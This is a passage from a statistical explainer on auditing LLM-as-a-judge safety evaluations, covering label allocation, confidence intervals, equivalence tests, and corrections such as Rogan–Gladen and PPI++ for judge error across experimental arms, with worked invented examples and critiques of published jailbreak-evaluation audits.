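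As before, *a* and *b* are the harmful shares among the labelled flagged and unflagged responses. In the baseline arm, the first term under the root is 0.0006 and the second is 0.245, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses. The standard errors of sensitivity are 2.2 points in the baseline arm and 4.6 in the treated arm, which gives the 35-point gap in sensitivity a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 45 points. This ignores a small gain in precision from having labelled a sizeable share of all the responses. The treated arm's 191 harmful responses estimate its sensitivity as precisely as about 111 found by random sampling would.

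Sampling by the judge's verdict saves few labels when comparing sensitivity if harm is rare. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence and sensitivities of 90% and 80%, suppose the judge's specificity is 95%. By our arithmetic, even the best split between flagged and unflagged responses would cut the 3,980 labels per arm by only about a tenth, and an equal split would increase them to about 6,100. At most about 1% of the unflagged responses are harmful, and the verdict doesn't show which ones. Annotators find these misses faster only if another signal, such as a score near the threshold, helps locate them.

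Sampling by verdict improves estimates of specificity much more, because all the false alarms are in the flagged group. If a judge flags 60 of an arm's 2,000 responses, annotators can read all 60 and count the false alarms exactly.

Timm and colleagues sampled by the judge's verdict, balancing 400 labels for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 between responses the judge had counted as jailbroken and responses it had not. This gave them 246 harmful responses after review, enough to estimate sensitivity for both models. But the published miss rate of 23.6% weights every label equally, so it doesn't account for how often the judge flagged responses overall. If the judge flagged only a fifth of all attempts on these two models, the weighted miss rate would be about 54% (our calculation).

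### Dividing the labels between groups

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing a fixed number of observations between groups. Each group's share should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. For yes-or-no labels this is:

labels in a group ∝ responses in the group × √(harmful share × (1 − harmful share))

A large group gets more labels, and so does a group in which harmful and harmless responses are closer to evenly mixed. For estimating the difference in harm rates between the invented arms, the rule works out as follows:

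| Group | Responses | Harmful share | Size × standard deviation | Labels out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, flagged | 640 | 89% | 200 | 152 |
| Baseline, unflagged | 1,360 | 2% | 190 | 144 |
| Treated, flagged | 360 | 83.5% | 134 | 101 |
| Treated, unflagged | 1,640 | 12% | 533 | 403 |

About half of the labels go to the treated arm's unflagged responses, which contain most of the judge's misses. The best division depends on what the researchers want to estimate, however. The next table gives the standard error of each estimate, in percentage points, under four ways of dividing 800 labels (arithmetic):

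| Division of the 800 labels | Difference in harm rates | Gap in sensitivity | Gap in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 200 per group | 2.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Proportional to group size | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Best for the difference in harm rates | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Best for the gap in sensitivity | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The last row puts 710 of the 800 labels in the two unflagged groups and 11 in the baseline's flagged group, which makes the specificity estimate almost useless. Dividing the labels to estimate the difference in harm rates precisely is a good compromise. An equal division would need about 1,080 labels to reach the same precision.

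To apply Neyman's rule, researchers need the harmful share in each group. They can estimate it from a small pilot, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does with about ten labels of each kind. That paper uses its pilot to divide later labels between the two true classes, which works only if researchers can influence how many of each they get. In a new audit, the true class is unknown until someone reads the response, so dividing labels by the judge's verdict is more practical.

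A pilot of ten labels is also too small to use without adjustment. In the baseline's unflagged group, where 2% of responses are harmful, ten labels would have an 82% chance of including no harmful ones. The rule would then give this group no further labels. The same paper avoids such extremes in its intervals by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the calibration counts. The same adjustment here would turn zero out of ten into one out of twelve, and the group would keep a reasonable share of the labels.

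### Choosing an interval and a test

For a single rate from a random sample, the *Wilson interval* is a good default. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when the judge makes no errors. The Wilson interval still gives a sensible range, because it contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed count. In Timm and colleagues' audit, the judge made no false alarms on biological or cyber responses. The Wilson intervals are 0 to 16.1% for biology, with 20 harmless responses, and 0 to 4.0% for cyber, with 92. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also recommends Wilson for a single proportion, after simulating many methods on samples of fewer than 100.

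Interval formulas assume that the labels are correct. In the same audit, the first annotators labeled five of GPT-5.5's 100 responses successful jailbreaks, while the judge had labeled all five unsuccessful. The Wilson interval for the judge's miss rate was therefore 57% to 100%. Reviewers later decided that the judge's labels were right for all five.

*Newcombe's method* combines the Wilson intervals of two independent rates into an interval for their difference. In the invented experiment, the smaller audit, with 200 random labels per arm, found sensitivities of 95% (Wilson interval 86% to 98%) and 60% (46% to 72%), a difference of 35 points. To find the smallest plausible difference, the method squares the distances from 95% down to 86% and from 60% up to 72%, adds the squares, and subtracts the square root of the sum from 35 points. This gives 20 points when calculated from unrounded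 figures. For the upper limit, the method uses the distances from 95% up to 98% and from 60% down to 46%, and adds the square root instead, which gives 49 points.

*Fisher's exact test* is the usual way to get a p-value when counts are small. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the observed one if the judge's sensitivity were the same in both arms. In the first section's invented example of differential error, the judge flagged 16 of 20 harmful baseline responses and 5 of 10 treated ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

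These methods assume that every response in an arm had the same chance of selection, so they don't apply directly to an audit sampled by verdict. One solution is to calculate a Wilson interval for the harmful share of the unflagged group and put its endpoints into the weighted sensitivity formula. For the baseline arm, this gives a range of 89% to 98%, compared with 91% to just under 100% from the delta method. The Wilson-based range is more believable because the estimate is based on only four misses. Combining the two arms' ranges with Newcombe's method gives a gap of 24 to 44 points, very close to the delta method's 25 to 45.

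These intervals can be much too narrow when several responses share a prompt. If annotators label five responses to each prompt, and the correlation between the judge's errors on the same prompt is 0.3, the sample needs to be 2.2 times as large (1 + 4 × 0.3) as it would if the errors were independent. A *bootstrap* by prompt accounts for this correlation. The researchers draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the labelled responses to each drawn prompt, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

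*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow on samples of fewer than 100, and advises against using them at that size. It tested them on ordinary averages and differences. Intervals for sensitivity are likely to be less reliable, because only prompts with harmful responses affect it. If an arm's sample contains no misses, the redrawn samples won't contain any either, so the bootstrap interval for that arm's sensitivity will contain only 100%.

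When both arms answer the same prompts, researchers may want a paired test. The same paper recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two results differ. But for sensitivity, a pair counts only if both responses are truly harmful. A treatment that removes most of the harm leaves few such pairs, so the bootstrap by prompt is usually more practical.

### Why a non-significant gap doesn't show equal error

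If the judge caught 90% of harmful responses in one arm and 80% in the other, an audit with 62 harmful responses per arm would fail to detect the difference about two times in three (arithmetic).

Timm and colleagues compared miss rates on 85 harmful responses for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 161 for Grok 4.3. With samples of this size, they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 16 percentage points or more. This threshold is a simple calculation that ignores the weights.

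An *equivalence test* assumes that the gap in error rates is too large unless the data show otherwise. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest gap they could accept, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap above the margin and one against a gap below minus the margin. The judge passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin. For Gemini and Grok, that interval runs from about −8 to +11 points, so the judge would pass with a margin of 12 points and fail with a margin of 10.

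The margin should depend on the size of the claimed effect. By the earlier formula, the distortion is the sensitivity gap times the treated arm's harmful share, plus the false-alarm gap times its harmless share. In the invented experiment, the measured fall is 14 points and the treated arm is 25% harmful. Suppose the researchers accept a distortion of 7 points, half of the claimed effect, and allow 3.5 points for each kind of error. The margins are then 3.5/0.25 = 14 points for sensitivity and 3.5/0.75 ≈ 4.7 points for the false-alarm rate.

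If the true rates are equal, the number of responses needed per arm for 80% power is:

n = 2p(1 − p) × 8.56 / margin²

where p is the shared rate. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity in both arms, this gives:

| Total distortion accepted | Sensitivity margin | Harmful responses per arm | False-alarm margin | Harmless responses per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 14 points | 42 | 4.7 points | 374 |
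| 2 points | 4 points | 509 | 1.3 points | 4,577 |

The first row requires about 500 random labels per arm, which is feasible. The second requires more harmful responses than the treated arm contains. In the actual audit of 800 labels, the 90% interval for the sensitivity gap runs from about 27 to 43 points. The whole interval is well above even the 14-point margin, so the judge clearly fails.

When harm is rare, the sensitivity margin is loose and the false-alarm margin is very tight. If 2% of treated responses are harmful and the researchers accept a total distortion of 1 percentage point, sensitivity can differ by 25 points between arms, but the false-alarm rate can differ by only half a point. For a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate, confirming that the difference is within half a point would require labeling a random sample of about 6,500 harmless responses per arm. When harm is this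 rare, researchers should have annotators read every flagged response in both arms so that they can remove the false alarms from the comparison.

### An audit of a judge across four image conditions

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* concludes that judge error doesn't change its findings, based on 250 human labels with kappa between 0.50 and 0.68 in its four image conditions. It is right to check whether the errors vary by condition, but the conclusion depends on how large a difference the audit could have detected.

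For each condition, the paper gives the number of labels, the raw agreement, and the shares that the judge and the annotator each called successful attacks. These figures are enough to calculate the four confusion matrices. The last column gives the paper's own estimate of how much the attack success rate would change if human labels replaced the judge's.

| Condition | Labels | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Implied change in success rate |
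|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline image | 69 | 80% (33 of 41) | 11% (3 of 28) | +7.2 points |
| Padding added | 64 | 78% (25 of 32) | 19% (6 of 32) | +1.6 points |
| Random distracting images | 59 | 85% (29 of 34) | 28% (7 of 25) | −3.4 points |
| Relevant distracting images | 58 | 78% (28 of 36) | 27% (6 of 22) | +3.4 points |

The rebuilt rates are unweighted, and the sample includes extra responses near the judge's threshold, so the rates probably understate the judge's overall accuracy. The sensitivities are similar, but each comes from only 32 to 41 harmful responses. With samples this small, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity only if the gap was roughly 25 points or more (arithmetic). The paper calculates the smallest effects that its attack comparisons could detect, mostly between 6 and 10 points, but gives no such figure for the audit.

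The false-alarm rates look less equal. The judge wrongly counted 11% of failed attacks as successes in the baseline condition and 28% in the condition with random distracting images. The gap could be due to chance, since Fisher's test gives p = 0.16 and the Newcombe interval runs from −4 to +38 points. If the gap is real, it exaggerates the effect of adding distracting images.

Whether the judge's errors threaten a conclusion depends on the size of the effect. The paper's largest effects are for the model Gemma 3 4B. If the implied changes apply equally to this model, they would alter its results as follows (arithmetic):

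| Comparison on Gemma 3 4B | Effect by the judge's labels | Change implied by human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random distracting images against baseline | +34 points | −10.6 | +23 |
| Relevant distracting images against baseline | +30 points | −3.8 | +26 |
| Padding against baseline | +17 points | −5.6 | +11 |
| Random distracting images against padding, average of three responses per prompt | +7 points | −5.0 | +2 |

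The first two effects are large enough to remain after correcting for the judge's errors. If the labels were a simple random sample, the change of −10.6 points would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and the effect of random distracting images would still be at least 8 points anywhere in that range. The 7-point effect in the last row is less secure because the implied change removes most of it. Measuring that change to within 3.5 points, half of the effect, would take about 1,250 random labels per condition at this audit's disagreement rate. A simple random sample would probably contain fewer disagreements, so somewhat fewer labels would be needed.

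The audit also leaves out the experiment behind the paper's main finding, a 12-point fall in attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B when the images no longer relate to the request. If the judge's false-alarm rate differed by about 16 points between related and unrelated images, that could produce the whole fall. Nothing in the paper suggests a difference that large, but no human labels rule it out.

### Is checking 100 examples enough?

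Beyer and colleagues recommend that every paper on a new attack or defence include at least a small human check of its judge, for example on 100 responses. They are particularly concerned about judges that raise more false alarms on some models than on others, and 100 labels per arm can reveal a large difference of this kind. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% takes 76 harmless responses per arm, and a random sample of 100 will usually include that many if no more than a fifth of the responses are harmful.

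The same check is much weaker at detecting misses. In the invented experiment, 100 random labels from the treated arm would include about 25 harmful responses, and the judge would flag about 15 of them. The 95% interval for its sensitivity would then be 41% to 77%. Researchers who calculated sensitivity would notice the problem, but those who calculated only raw agreement would get 87%, which many would accept. If only 5% of responses were harmful, the sample would contain about five harmful ones. With exactly five, a judge that catches 60% of harmful responses would have a one-in-three chance of missing at most one.

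Elsewhere in their paper, Beyer and colleagues calculate that with 150 prompts, a measured attack success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of 42% to 58%, which they consider too uncertain for reliable comparisons. A check of 100 responses usually leaves far fewer than 150 harmful ones for estimating sensitivity.

The recommendation also doesn't specify how to divide the 100 responses between the new method and the baseline. If the researchers in the invented experiment labelled 50 random responses from each arm, they would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the 35-point gap in sensitivity. Labelling 100 from each arm would raise that chance to almost 90%, but they would still have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% (arithmetic).

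## How is the measured effect corrected once the errors are known?

Researchers correct a measured effect by estimating the true share of harmful responses in each arm and taking the difference. In the invented experiment, the true fall is 5 percentage points, but the judge measured 14. The audit of 800 responses gives harm rates of 29.8% and 24.9%, a fall of 5.0 points with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 9.2. The three methods researchers commonly use for this correction all work when each arm has its own labels, but they can give very inaccurate results when researchers use one arm's labels to correct the other.

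### Undoing the judge's errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest method in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of a screening test. They took the formula for the flagged share and solved it for prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / J

Subtracting the false positive rate removes the false alarms expected in an arm without harm, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage by that factor. With the true error rates of the invented experiment, the baseline's harm rate is (32% − 5%)/0.90 = 30% and the treated arm's is (18% − 4%)/0.56 = 25%.

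*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies this formula to a model's accuracy, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* writes it for a failure rate, which is closer to a safety experiment. The first of these papers also gives a standard error for the corrected rate, *h*:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *h*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / J

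Here *p* is the share flagged among *n* judged responses, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful responses. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels, and dividing by J magnifies all three.

The paper tested its intervals in simulations with 1,000 judged responses, 200 labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did. The paper also tested its intervals on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

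Intervals are narrower if researchers divide the labels well between harmless and harmful responses. The paper's rule is:

harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/share flagged − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate)

For the invented treated arm, this gives about 1.4 harmless labels for each harmful one, compared with three in a random sample. The rule is only approximate here because it assumes sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100%.

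The Rogan–Gladen formula can return impossible values when the error rates don't apply to the responses being corrected. For example, the MLCommons judge flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests, and correcting that figure with the judge's published error rates would give a harm rate of −59% (arithmetic).

### Adding up the labelled groups

The stratified estimate doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It multiplies the size of each audited group by the share of harmful responses that annotators found in it:

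prevalence = share flagged × harmful share among flagged + share unflagged × harmful share among unflagged

The corrected rate for the baseline arm is 0.32 × 89% + 0.68 × 2% = 29.8%. For the treated arm, it is 0.18 × 83.5% + 0.82 × 12% = 24.9%. A rate calculated this way can't fall below zero or exceed 100%.

To calculate the standard error, researchers square each group's share of its arm, multiply by harmful share × (1 − harmful share), and divide by the number of labels in the group. They then add the results for all four groups and take the square root. The standard error is 2.2 points, which gives the interval of 0.7 to 9.2.

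This interval excludes the judge's estimate of 14 points by a wide margin but only just excludes zero. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence that the judge's labels inflated the effect than that the training worked. The corrected relative reduction is 17%, compared with 44% using the judge's labels.

The interval applies to the 4,000 responses in the experiment. For new responses from the same two models, it widens to about 0.2 to 9.7 points (arithmetic). Without the judge, people would have to label about 1,340 randomly chosen responses to get an equally precise estimate.

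Putting the audit's weighted error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly the same two harm rates, 29.8% and 24.9%, because both methods rearrange the same estimated counts. The methods give different answers when the error rates come from an unweighted random sample or from another set of responses.

### Starting from the human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts from the harm rate in a random sample that people have labelled, and uses the judge to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the whole arm:

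prevalence = harmful share of sample + *λ* × (share flagged in whole arm − share flagged in sample)

If the sample happens to contain too many flagged responses, it probably contains too many harmful ones as well, so the second term lowers the estimate. The weight *λ* sets the size of this adjustment. The original method uses a weight of 1. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that chooses the weight from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, so a well-chosen weight should never do worse than human labels alone, at least in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, the best weight is the harmful share among flagged responses minus the harmful share among unflagged ones. (The published formulas compare the sample with the unlabelled responses instead of the whole arm, which only rescales the weight.)

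Suppose annotators label 200 random responses from the invented treated arm. The judge flags 18% of the whole arm, so the sample should contain about 36 flagged responses, but by chance it contains 44, or 22%. Annotators find that 37 of the 44 flagged responses and 19 of the 156 unflagged ones are harmful, so the harm rate in the sample is 28%. The best weight is 37/44 − 19/156, or 0.72, and the PPI++ estimate is 28% + 0.72 × (18% − 22%) = 25.1%.

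*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the same form, with a weight of 1/J. The methods can therefore be compared on this one sample:

| Method | Weight | Estimated harm (true value 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 28.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.72 | 25.1% |
| Original PPI | 1 | 24.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.63 | 21.5% |

PPI++ works well here because the sample has too many flagged responses but is otherwise typical. Rogan–Gladen overcorrects because it adjusts for the 4-point gap in the flagged share as if it were a real difference in harm between two sets of responses. That adjustment would be right if the labels came from another dataset with more harm, but they come from a random sample of the same arm, so the gap is due to chance.

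### Which correction is most precise?

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this difference matters in general. With yes-or-no labels and a large random sample, PPI++ and the stratified estimate are equally precise, and no standard method does better. The original PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last. For the invented experiment with 400 random labels per arm, the formulas give these margins of error (arithmetic):

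| Method, with separate labels for each arm | 95% margin for the fall in harm |
|---|---|
| PPI++ or stratified estimate | ±4.5 points |
| Original PPI | ±5.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.1 points |

Here Rogan–Gladen is less precise than using the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when this happens. If a judge has 95% sensitivity and specificity, the method is more precise only when between about 6% and 94% of responses are harmful. At 90%, the range shrinks to between 17% and 83%, and below about 85% the method is never more precise. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the method to help, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

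Rogan–Gladen is therefore a poor choice when harm is rare. PPI++ is safer, but it gains little from the judge's labels. At 2% prevalence, even a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity reduces the number of human labels needed by at most about a quarter (arithmetic).

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used human labels for a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. But these judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and using them with PPI++ did not narrow the intervals. By simple arithmetic, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide.

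### Can one arm's labels correct the other?

Labelling only the baseline arm would halve the work, but those labels can correct the treated arm only if certain properties are the same in both arms. Which properties must match depends on the correction method.

Take the first section's example of equal error, in which the judge has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both arms and the treatment halves the harm from 20% to 10%. The judge flags 24% of baseline responses and 17% of treated ones. Correcting the treated arm with the baseline's labels gives (arithmetic):

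| Method | What must be the same in both arms | Treated harm (true value 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 10% |
| Original PPI | Judge's flagged share minus true harm | 13% |
| Stratified estimate | Harmful share among flagged and among unflagged | 16% |

Only Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer. Even with equal error rates, precision falls from 67% to 47% as harm becomes rarer, so the stratified estimate of the treated model's harm is too high. PPI++ has the same problem with borrowed labels unless its weight is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

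*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled set and the test set contain different shares of correct answers. In the paper's simulation, that share was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while the other corrections were biased whenever the two shares differed.

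This result requires the judge's verdict to depend only on the true label, and in the same way in both sets. The paper acknowledges that length or style could break this condition, and suggests estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. In the invented experiment, the judge flags every openly harmful response and half of the hedged ones in both arms, so the sensitivity measured for each style in one arm would apply in the other. Researchers would still have to sort all the responses by style and check that the same is true of specificity.

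Without that step, the condition fails in the invented experiment, and every correction that uses one set of figures for both arms is wrong (arithmetic):

| Correction | Baseline harm | Treated harm | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 18% | 14 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled error rates | 37% | 18% | 19 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, baseline error rates for both | 30% | 14% | 16 points |
| Stratified estimate, pooled shares | 33% | 22% | 11 points |
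| True values | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Rogan–Gladen with shared rates does worse than no correction because the fall that it divides by J includes the part that the judge's errors created. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the resulting error in the arm that borrows its rates:

error = [prevalence × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − prevalence) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

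Correcting the treated arm with the baseline's error rates gives a bias of [0.25 × (−35) − 0.75 × 1]/0.90, or −10.6 points, so a true rate of 25% is estimated as 14%. A worse judge has a smaller J, so the same mismatch in error rates produces a larger bias.

### The surrogacy condition

Companies face a similar question when they consider replacing users with a language model in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, analyse it with a condition from medical research called *surrogacy*. A cheap measurement satisfies this condition if the version a person received gives no further information about the outcome you care about once you know the measurement's value and the person's background characteristics.

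For a safety judge, surrogacy means that responses with the same verdict, flagged or unflagged, are equally likely to be harmful in every arm. The stratified estimate requires this if researchers pool the arms. The invented experiment violates this assumption, because 2% of unflagged responses are harmful in the baseline arm and 12% in the treated arm.

If a treatment changes the amount of harm and the judge is imperfect, surrogacy and equal error rates can't both hold. Suppose surrogacy holds, with 80% of flagged responses and 5% of unflagged ones harmful in both arms, and the treatment cuts the flagged share from 40% to 20%. Harm then falls from 35% to 20%, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 91% to 80% and its specificity rises from 88% to 95%. Researchers who want to share labels between arms must therefore choose which assumption to make. Equal error rates seem more natural for a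 judge that scores each response separately, but neither assumption is safe without labels from both arms.

Persson and colleagues propose a test of surrogacy. Researchers learn the relation between the automated measurement and the human outcome from both arms together, then check on separate data whether it predicts the right average in each arm. In the invented experiment, the pooled shares predict 33% harm in the baseline arm and 22% in the treated arm, while the true rates are 30% and 25%. With an audit large enough to detect those 3-point errors, researchers would reject surrogacy. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the relation may hold for old treatments and fail for a new one.

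They applied their method to 417 experiments on the news site Upworthy that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. GPT-4o-mini's predicted click rates recovered only 39% of the true effect. The best calibration on human data raised this to about 68% (calculated). The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show that calibration removed it.

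Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that past success gives limited reassurance because the conditions for replacing humans can't be verified for a treatment that nobody has tested on people, and they become less plausible the more the treatment differs from earlier ones. A judge's error rates on older defences are similarly weak evidence about its error rates on a defence that makes the model write in a new way.

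### A correction that made a real comparison worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* used simulations to test what happens when the judge's error rates differ between two models but researchers correct both with one model's rates. The true difference between the models was 5 points. In one series, J differed between the models by only 0.05, yet the Rogan–Gladen intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. In another series, J was 0.3 for one model and the gap in J between the models increased. Once the gap reached 0.3, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

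PPI++ with separate labels for each model did much better. Its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time throughout the first series, and it remained fairly stable in the second. But the simulated data met the method's assumptions, so it could do worse on real data.

The paper's real example is the biology comparison, from the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, in which both judges wrongly put Gemma 3 12B behind Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper used a random third of the questions as a labelled set and estimated the difference on the rest:

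| Gemma minus Qwen, in points (true value +4.8) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
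| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Using Qwen's error rates for both models made the incorrect estimate two to three times as large, and the intervals still excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Most of this is probably due to chance in which questions were labelled. Because J is so low on Gemma's answers, PPI++ gives the judge very little weight and relies on the human labels. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at about 81%, so Gemma must have answered about that share of the labelled questions correctly, compared with 77% of the others. The results for both judges used the same labelled questions, so they aren't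 independent failures.

In biology, the paper's checks on shared error rates, J and the difference in J, showed clear warning signs. J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's, and the intervals for the difference in J were far from zero.

The difference in the judge's error rates was harder to detect in mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate (a true difference of +0.3 points). With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference, −0.25 to +0.02, included zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction with Qwen's error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0), while PPI++ estimated a difference of −0.9 points. As the paper points out, sharing error rates can therefore be unsafe even when the interval for the difference in J includes zero.

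### What to do when the arms differ

If the judge's error rates differ between arms, researchers should publish both the raw and the corrected effect. For the invented experiment, they would report that the judge measured a fall of 14 points and that the corrected fall, based on human labels, was 5.0 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 9.2. They should also name the correction method, give the number of labels in each arm, and state whether each arm was corrected with its own labels. They should choose the method before seeing the results, because different methods can give very different estimates, as in the biology example. The stratified estimate is a good default for an audit that sampled by the judge's verdict, and PPI++ for one that sampled at random.

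Researchers should base their claim on the corrected effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises them to weaken a claim when the checks look bad, instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result. The researchers in the invented experiment could say that the training probably reduced harm, by between 1 and 9 points, but no longer that it nearly halved harm. If J is close to zero in either arm, the judge adds almost no information there, and the comparison should use only the human labels.

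More labels can support a stronger claim if they are added to the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. In the invented audit, three quarters of the variance comes from the treated arm's unflagged responses. Labeling another 400 of them would narrow the interval to about 2 to 8 points if the harmful share stayed the same (arithmetic).

Repairing the judge makes more sense if the researchers plan to use it again. The responses it missed in the audit show what needs fixing. Here, the judge's prompt could explain how to treat harmful advice that follows a warning. The researchers then rerun the revised judge on both arms and audit it on fresh responses. If the repair raised sensitivity and specificity to 95% in both arms, 800 new labels would estimate the fall to within about 2.7 points (arithmetic). The researchers should limit the number of revisions in advance and report every audit,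 because otherwise they could keep revising the judge until the effect they hoped for reappeared.

A repaired judge can also go out of date. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* explains that if teams release product changes based on automated scores, without testing them on users, they can't notice when the scores stop predicting what users do. The paper recommends still sending a random fraction of the changes to a real experiment. For a safety judge, the equivalent is to label a small random sample from every new arm, even after earlier audits have gone well.

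If people label every response, the result no longer depends on the judge. In the invented experiment, this would take 3,200 more labels, which is expensive but possible. The fall in the harm rate in these 4,000 responses would then be known exactly, apart from the annotators' own mistakes, and the interval for new responses from the two models would be about 2 to 8 points. When there are millions of responses, people can't read them all, but they can label a random sample from each arm and compare the harm rates directly. This is often the better use of a labelling budget when the judge is weak or harm is rare.
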